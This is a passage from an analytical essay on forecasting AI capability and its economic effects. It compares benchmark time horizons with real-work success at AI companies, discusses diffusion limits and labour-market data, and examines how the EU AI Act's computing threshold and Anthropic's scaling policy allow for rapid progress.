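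The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which could lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Testing each new model on the same old assignments would show the direction of the bias.

People also sometimes intervene in tasks that agents complete successfully. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the agents saved less time on those tasks than their length suggests.

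Even when agents complete tasks without help, the remaining work limits how much they speed up research. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would finish twice as fast, and better agents for the first half would not increase that speedup. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become bottlenecks, and says computing power may become one too.

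OpenAI's figures on agent use and model progress fit this expectation. In October the typical researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured since late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two indices use different benchmarks. The comparison may also understate the agents' effect, because most of the period came before the surge in their use, and research done in October may not yet have reached a finished model.

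Choosing what to research is a likely bottleneck. Infobae reports that when OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited all of them to people. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights.

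### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these company records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. The 80% horizons on real work are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons converted from the models' index scores, which are 33 times longer for OpenAI, or almost nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google. He also argues that the gap is widening.

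Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for faulty tasks and failures in the agents' tools. The correction is fair and works against his own argument, since the gap would be larger than 33-fold without it. He says the adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions. However, he labels only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two companies' gaps are not strictly comparable.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less solid. The nine hours are an estimate from Naam's rule of thumb for converting index points into doublings, not a measurement. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Because that model dates from the spring, this comparison probably understates the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times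 affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A comparison of levels, such as Naam's, is therefore less certain than a comparison of growth rates.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR bases its task lengths on people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's own maintainers in its earlier comparison. Naam accepts that a gap of up to tenfold was expected for this reason, but stresses that the 33-fold gap is much larger. If OpenAI's task lengths assume someone who already knows the project, adjusting for METR's 5-to-18-fold difference reduces the gap to about two to seven times. But OpenAI bases its lengths on estimates of how long "a human" would take, so they may not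 assume that familiarity.

Any remaining gap probably exists because real work is messy. Understanding AI points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Models also did poorly on messy tasks in METR's first study. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

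METR has since tested newer models on work that requires judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving exponentially on some other abilities.

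### If the gap stays constant, and if it widens

If real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons, a 33-fold gap between them delays a forecast by only about 21 months. Closing the gap takes about five doublings (2^5 is 32), at 129 days each. By about September 2028, AI would be able to do on real work what benchmarks suggest it can do now. A forecaster could keep the same growth curve and make every date 21 months later.

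METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides a precedent for a constant gap. It found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving is a precedent for slower growth, at around 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a 33-fold improvement takes more than eight years.

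OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check on whether the gap is widening. The calculation below uses the logarithmic midpoint of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws a success curve like METR's through the two results for each month.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 153 days |
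| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 572 days |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the agents' odds of success, but in October it cut them by only 37%, which means agents had improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Naam may therefore be right that the gap is widening for work that AI must get right nearly every time, even if it is fairly stable for work that people can check and redo.

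The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in success rates because they lie far below the task lengths used to calculate them. If agents had succeeded at 33% rather than 35% of the longer tasks in October, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have moved by only about five minutes. Changes in what researchers delegate could easily shift a success rate by two points.

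Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly AI is improving. METR says it mainly creates tasks that models may be able to complete within one or two years, and scores on such tasks may rise faster than success on ordinary work.

This table shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from Naam's estimate of 16 minutes and includes a middle case in which real-work horizons take twice as long to double as METR's.

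| Doubling time on real work | Time to improve 33-fold | 80% horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 129 days | 21 months | 13.5 hours |
| 153 days | 25 months | 7.3 hours |
| 258 days | 43 months | 1.9 hours |
| 572 days | 7.9 years | 39 minutes |

An agent that reliably completes 13-hour tasks could take over projects that fill most of two working days. One that is reliable only up to 39 minutes would still need somebody to divide the work into small pieces and check the results. If the gap is widening, delaying every forecast date by 21 months is not enough, and forecasters need a growth rate measured on real work.

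### Speed limits on diffusion

Even reliable AI has to spread before it can change an economy. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take a long time. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, whose benefits and risks arise mainly when people use them.

They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can move. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the least predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the downsides of delaying its modernisation are obvious.

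Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that 40% of adults use AI, but that they use it in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

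These figures are old by AI standards, but the argument does not depend on AI staying as it was. The disappointment with GPT-5 made some readers more receptive to the idea of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers had misunderstood the idea, which predicts slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. Neither new benchmark records nor disappointing models are therefore evidence for or against their view. However, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

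The best-known adoption statistics measure how many people use AI, which is only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That is strong evidence that people can start using AI quickly, but it doesn't show that they have reorganised their work around it.

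The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. An AI agent could build the software that connects it to a company's records, or train the staff who use it, whereas electricity did not get better at installing itself. AI could therefore weaken some of the limits on its own diffusion, though it could not vote to change the law.

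Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that the disagreement depends on whether AI can improve without lessons from real use. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for 20 years because every stage needed careful trials on real roads. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Programming and mathematics are more like chess, since a computer can check the answer and the AI can practise without customers. Managing a hospital ward is more like driving. A single date for AI's "transformation of the economy" is therefore likely to be wrong for many industries.

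### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasts of slow effects can also rely on static models. As an example, Erdil cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate rests on figures for how much work AI could do, how much of that work would be worth automating, and how much money automating it would save.

In Erdil's reconstruction of Acemoglu's estimate, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and businesses would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 30% of the labour cost on these tasks, and labour makes up half of their total cost, so they would become 15% cheaper. Producing the same output for 85% of the cost raises productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives an overall productivity gain of about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's result.

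All of these figures describe a technology at a particular time. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable if future AI is just a better version of 2024's language models. But he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks that AI can't do yet, which the calculation leaves out.

Because the figures multiply, modest changes in each can change the result a lot. Doubling both the share of tasks that AI can affect and the share worth automating raises the estimate from 0.8% to 3.2%. Doubling the cost savings as well raises it to 7.9%. These calculations show how quickly the estimate would go out of date if AI improved in several ways at once, but they are not forecasts.

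Erdil's argument is compatible with the one from speed limits, because Erdil asks what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long its abilities take to have an effect. A bank that needs five years to reorganise around today's AI may well need several more to use abilities that arrive in 2028. The prospect of new abilities is therefore a strong objection to a ten-year forecast like Acemoglu's, because some of them will have time to spread, but it hardly affects a forecast for 2027.

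### The American economy in late 2026

The clearest economic effects so far come from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, even though spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 2.5% of GDP. Spending that would not have happened without the boom came to 1.3% of GDP, and about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output. Adding the stock market boom raises the effect on GDP to about 0.6%, and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

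These estimates measure how much people are spending because they expect AI to be valuable. They would be the same even if the new data centres never did any useful work. Furman believes AI has also started to raise productivity slightly, but he left this out of the estimates and calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find small and mixed effects on jobs so far, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. American productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but they think most of the reasons predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they expect most of the transition is still to come.

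*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses US Census Bureau data and reports that 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. With so little use, even very capable AI would have only a small effect on national productivity.

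Unemployment figures show no obvious sign of job losses from AI either. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compared workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Since 2022, the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 in the least exposed. If AI were already eliminating many jobs, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

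Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that occupations exposed to AI differ from others in how much tariffs affect them, how much firms overhired during the pandemic, and how easily people can work from home. Any of these differences could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

Knowing exactly what AI will do at work would not be enough to predict what happens to employment. The Carnegie Endowment divides the debate into two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Two economists could agree that AI will do half of an accountant's tasks by 2030, but one may expect firms to employ fewer accountants while the other expects lower prices to bring in more clients.

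GDP also misses some of AI's benefits. Someone who gets a useful, free explanation of a tax form is better off, but national output may not change. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI, the value to users beyond what they pay, is $172 billion a year in the United States. That is roughly 0.5% of GDP, which Furman's figures imply is about $34 trillion.

### When "nothing has changed yet" is evidence

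Whether the lack of large effects counts against fast forecasts depends on what they predicted for this date. Suppose a fast view and a slow view seem equally likely. Under the fast view, the chance of mass job losses by the end of 2026 was 60%, compared with 5% under the slow view. If the job losses don't happen, the probability of the fast view falls from 50% to about 30%. If the chance of job losses this early had been only 10% under the fast view, its probability would fall only to 49%.

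The lack of large effects so far should considerably reduce the credibility of anyone who promised mass unemployment by 2026, but it hardly affects that of forecasters such as Todd, who expected no large effects yet. "Nothing has changed yet" becomes a static judgement when people use it to predict 2030 without asking whether AI's reliability or use is growing.

It takes a long time to tell these possibilities apart using national statistics. If AI raises output by 0.1% this year and the effect doubles annually, it will reach 0.8% in three years and 6.4% in six. This year, economists couldn't distinguish it from an effect that will stay at 0.1%. The difference should appear sooner in how reliably AI does real work and how heavily firms use it.

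If agents' 80% horizon on a fixed set of real assignments grows from minutes to most of a working day by the end of 2028, but most firms that use AI still confine it to a few functions, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, because slow organisational change would be holding back the use of capable AI. If the horizon is still under an hour by then, limited capability would be enough to explain slow diffusion, and Naam's criticism of the benchmarks would look right. If both reliability and use have risen sharply but productivity has not, the bottleneck must be in work that AI doesn't do, or firms must be using the saved time for something that doesn't raise output. Narayanan and Kapoor report the latter in legal services, where competing sides use AI to do more work against each other.

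According to the Census figures, 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were already using AI at the start of 2026. Any effect on productivity should therefore show up in those firms before it is visible in the economy as a whole.

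## Writing plans and rules that allow for improvement

Many decisions organisations make depend on a forecast of AI, though few organisations publish one. Suppose that in 2023 a school let pupils write history coursework at home because chatbots invented their sources. The decision was sensible, but the handbook didn't give the reason for the rule, so nobody thought to reread it when chatbots began looking things up. A law with a fixed technical threshold can go out of date in the same way.

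A safety judgement that a company makes only once, when it releases a model, can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people attach new tools to it and find new uses for it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning from the filing for Anthropic's share sale that emergent capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

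### What to write down

A plan can safely depend on something AI can't do today if the planners write down what would make them change it. The table shows such a record for an invented software firm that gives month-long projects only to people.

| What to record | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| The limitation | No AI agent can complete a month-long project (160 hours of work) without help |
| Its date and evidence | In February 2026, the best model METR had measured had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours |
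| The result that would overturn it | An agent completes five of ten past projects to a standard the firm's managers would accept |
| The review date | One test now, and another in February 2027 |
| The cost of acting early | Training managers to supervise agents that can't yet do the work |
| The cost of acting late | Losing contracts to competitors who use agents |

The firm should decide what result would change the plan before it runs the test, because managers who don't want to change the plan can always find fault with the output afterwards. It should also test agents on its own projects, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours and agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks.

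### Working out the review date

The review date comes from a short formula:

time until the target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from 12 hours to 160 is a 13.3-fold increase, or 3.74 doublings. That takes about 16 months at METR's recent doubling time of 129 days and about 26 months at the older rate of seven months. The 12-hour figure is for a model from February 2026, so the projected dates for reaching 160 hours are June 2027 and April 2028. If the firm did the calculation in December 2026 and counted from then, both dates would be ten months too late.

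The starting level is also uncertain. METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the date could be much earlier or later.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Reaches 160 hours at 129 days per doubling | Reaches 160 hours at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 | November 2026 |

Both dates in the bottom row have already passed, so the firm should run one test immediately. The next review should come before June 2027, the earlier of the two central dates. If the firm waited until April 2028 and the faster rate proved right, its plan would have been wrong for ten months, and the horizon would have reached about 860 hours. If it reviews early and finds that agents still fail, it has lost a few days of testing and can rerun the formula from a newer starting point. The firm also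 needs time to act on the result, so if retraining managers takes four months, the review has to happen by February 2027.

A firm that can't check and redo the work should use the 80% horizon instead. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) estimates by eye that this horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, and about every six and a half months over the longer trend. Naam puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. At those rates, an agent would reach 160 hours between summer 2027 and early 2029. The post adds that the trend may have slowed for the latest models, and OpenAI's records of real work suggest a much later date.

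Review intervals can go out of date too. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between its model evaluations from three months to six, according to its public log of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round had finished three days late, and the company wanted to avoid rushed tests. In six months, a time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, but 2.7-fold if it doubles every 129 days. An organisation can avoid this problem by scheduling reviews once per expected doubling instead of at fixed intervals.

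### Comparing the cost of acting early and late

Even a good forecast doesn't settle what to do. Let *E* be the cost of acting on a change that doesn't come, *L* the cost of failing to act on one that does, and *p* the chance that it comes. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, which means when

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

Suppose that training managers to supervise agents would cost the firm $20,000, and that being unprepared would lose it $180,000 in contracts. Training is then worthwhile if the chance of the change is above about 10%. Suppose also that dismissing half of the programmers too early would cost $1.8 million in abandoned projects and rehiring, while waiting too long would waste $200,000 in salaries. The firm should then be at least 90% sure of the change before dismissing them. A forecast of 40% would justify the training but not the dismissals.

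People who disagree about AI can therefore often agree on cheap preparations. They need to settle their disagreement only when a step is expensive and hard to reverse.

### The computing threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model with that much computation cost an estimated tens of millions of euros.

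A fixed number like this can become wrong in two ways. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If training a model took 2 × 10^25 operations one year, training an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10^24 the next, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies train models above 10^25, so the class comes to include many that are no longer among the most advanced.

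The Act has a remedy for each problem. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

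These provisions make the Act much less static than it looks from the number alone. But under Article 51, the Commission is to amend the threshold "when necessary", with no date or result that would require it to act. Any change therefore depends on officials noticing the need for one, and people who underestimate growth are bad at judging when it calls for action. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026, though this doesn't prove the Commission is late, since an old threshold can still be useful.

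### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the threshold triggers extra safety measures when the company observes or anticipates such a speed-up.

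Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, defined the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic specified the rate of improvement in version 3.1. The two measures differed greatly in METR's later assessment, in which staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity but capabilities were improving only about twice as fast.

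For much of 2026, Anthropic looked for the speed-up in its current models and had trouble measuring it. In May, METR (2026) objected that the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI can do all of the research. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR recommended larger surveys and other evidence that would give earlier warning. By August, according to Webull, Anthropic still judged that the pace had not doubled, but it was less confident because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

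In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always spotted a significant acceleration straight away. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first describes a single model and the second describes where the company expects its research to go.

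METR's figures show why the word "anticipates" matters. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of two, so a rule based only on observation would have left people arguing over whether it applied. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR thinks, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the policy also covers expected speed-ups, Anthropic could act without settling whether it had crossed the threshold.

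However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation, especially when the company keeps the evidence to itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended removing much of the evidence from METR's public report, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

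The EU threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training. Developers can calculate this without waiting for test results, and regulators can check it, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Anthropic's threshold is more closely tied to the danger it is meant to detect, but the company both measures the speed-up and decides whether it qualifies.

### How law can correct for the bias

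Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, argue that the law may systematically respond late to anything that grows exponentially. Officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may see it clearly but answer to voters who don't. Teichman and Zamir name AI as one case where regulation may fall behind, though their main examples are COVID-19 and climate change. They acknowledge that they can't show how much of any delay was caused by the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, because researchers have studied this bias in individuals, not governments.

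The pandemic does show how much harm a delay can do. Teichman and Zamir cite a simulation of New York City in which starting social distancing on the actual date led to 203,261 cases by the end of May 2020. Starting a week earlier led to 41,366 cases, and starting a week later led to 1,407,600. But a delay in regulating AI need not be as harmful, because a doubling of AI's time horizon does no harm by itself, whereas each new infection does.

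One of their remedies is to give experts a formal role. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, a committee of experts advises on an emissions limit for each five-year period, and elected politicians make the final decision. A similar committee for AI would have to report far more often, because five years contain almost nine doublings if each takes seven months, and 14 if each takes 129 days.

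Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In April 2020, experts' median forecast for British COVID-19 cases by the end of the year was 4 million, and the public's was 250,000. Teichman and Zamir put the outcome at about 6.4 million.

Another remedy is to present growth in a form people can follow. Doubling times help, and so does breaking a forecast into stages. In an American experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, people who worked out the spread of the virus in five steps of three days, instead of one step of 15, were less biased and more willing to support a lockdown. For loans, they recommend telling borrowers the total cost in dollars so that they don't have to work it out from an interest rate. An AI policy could likewise list the expected horizon for each quarter beside the rule, so that readers don't have to calculate the growth themselves.

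A measure that comes early enough to work may look excessive to the judges who review it. Teichman and Zamir want judges to consider that a harsh early step may restrict people less in the end than a gradual response that fails. They also think courts can push a slow government to act, as the German and Dutch courts did on carbon emissions. This remedy is riskier for AI, because judges would have to decide which growth forecast to believe.

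### When forecasts fail and rules keep changing

Planning for improvement can also do harm. If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now be short of them. Teichman and Zamir warn that it would be overly cautious to treat everything that grows quickly as a threat needing a fierce response. They suggest close monitoring until the evidence is better. For an employer or a hospital, that usually means preparing for a change but keeping the old arrangement until the agreed test result arrives.

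Rules that change often are also hard to follow. Legal scholar Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. A developer planning a training run wants to know which duties will apply when it ends, and every power to adjust the threshold makes those duties harder to predict.

Anthropic's policy had four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The February rewrite was substantial, while most of the later changes were modest, such as the clearer definition of the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Because the company can change the policy at any time, he reads it as a plan that depends on trust rather than a set of commitments.

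An earlier change shows how flexibility can weaken a rule just as it starts to apply. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said it had since defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that these were still missing.

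A rule can allow for improvement without being this unstable if its duties stay fixed and only the numbers and tests change. Rule-makers can announce changes on set dates, with reasons, and apply them only to models that companies have not yet started training. It also helps if the organisation that has to obey the rule can't rewrite it. Under the AI Act, the Commission changes the threshold and developers comply with it, whereas Anthropic both changes its own rules and complies with them.
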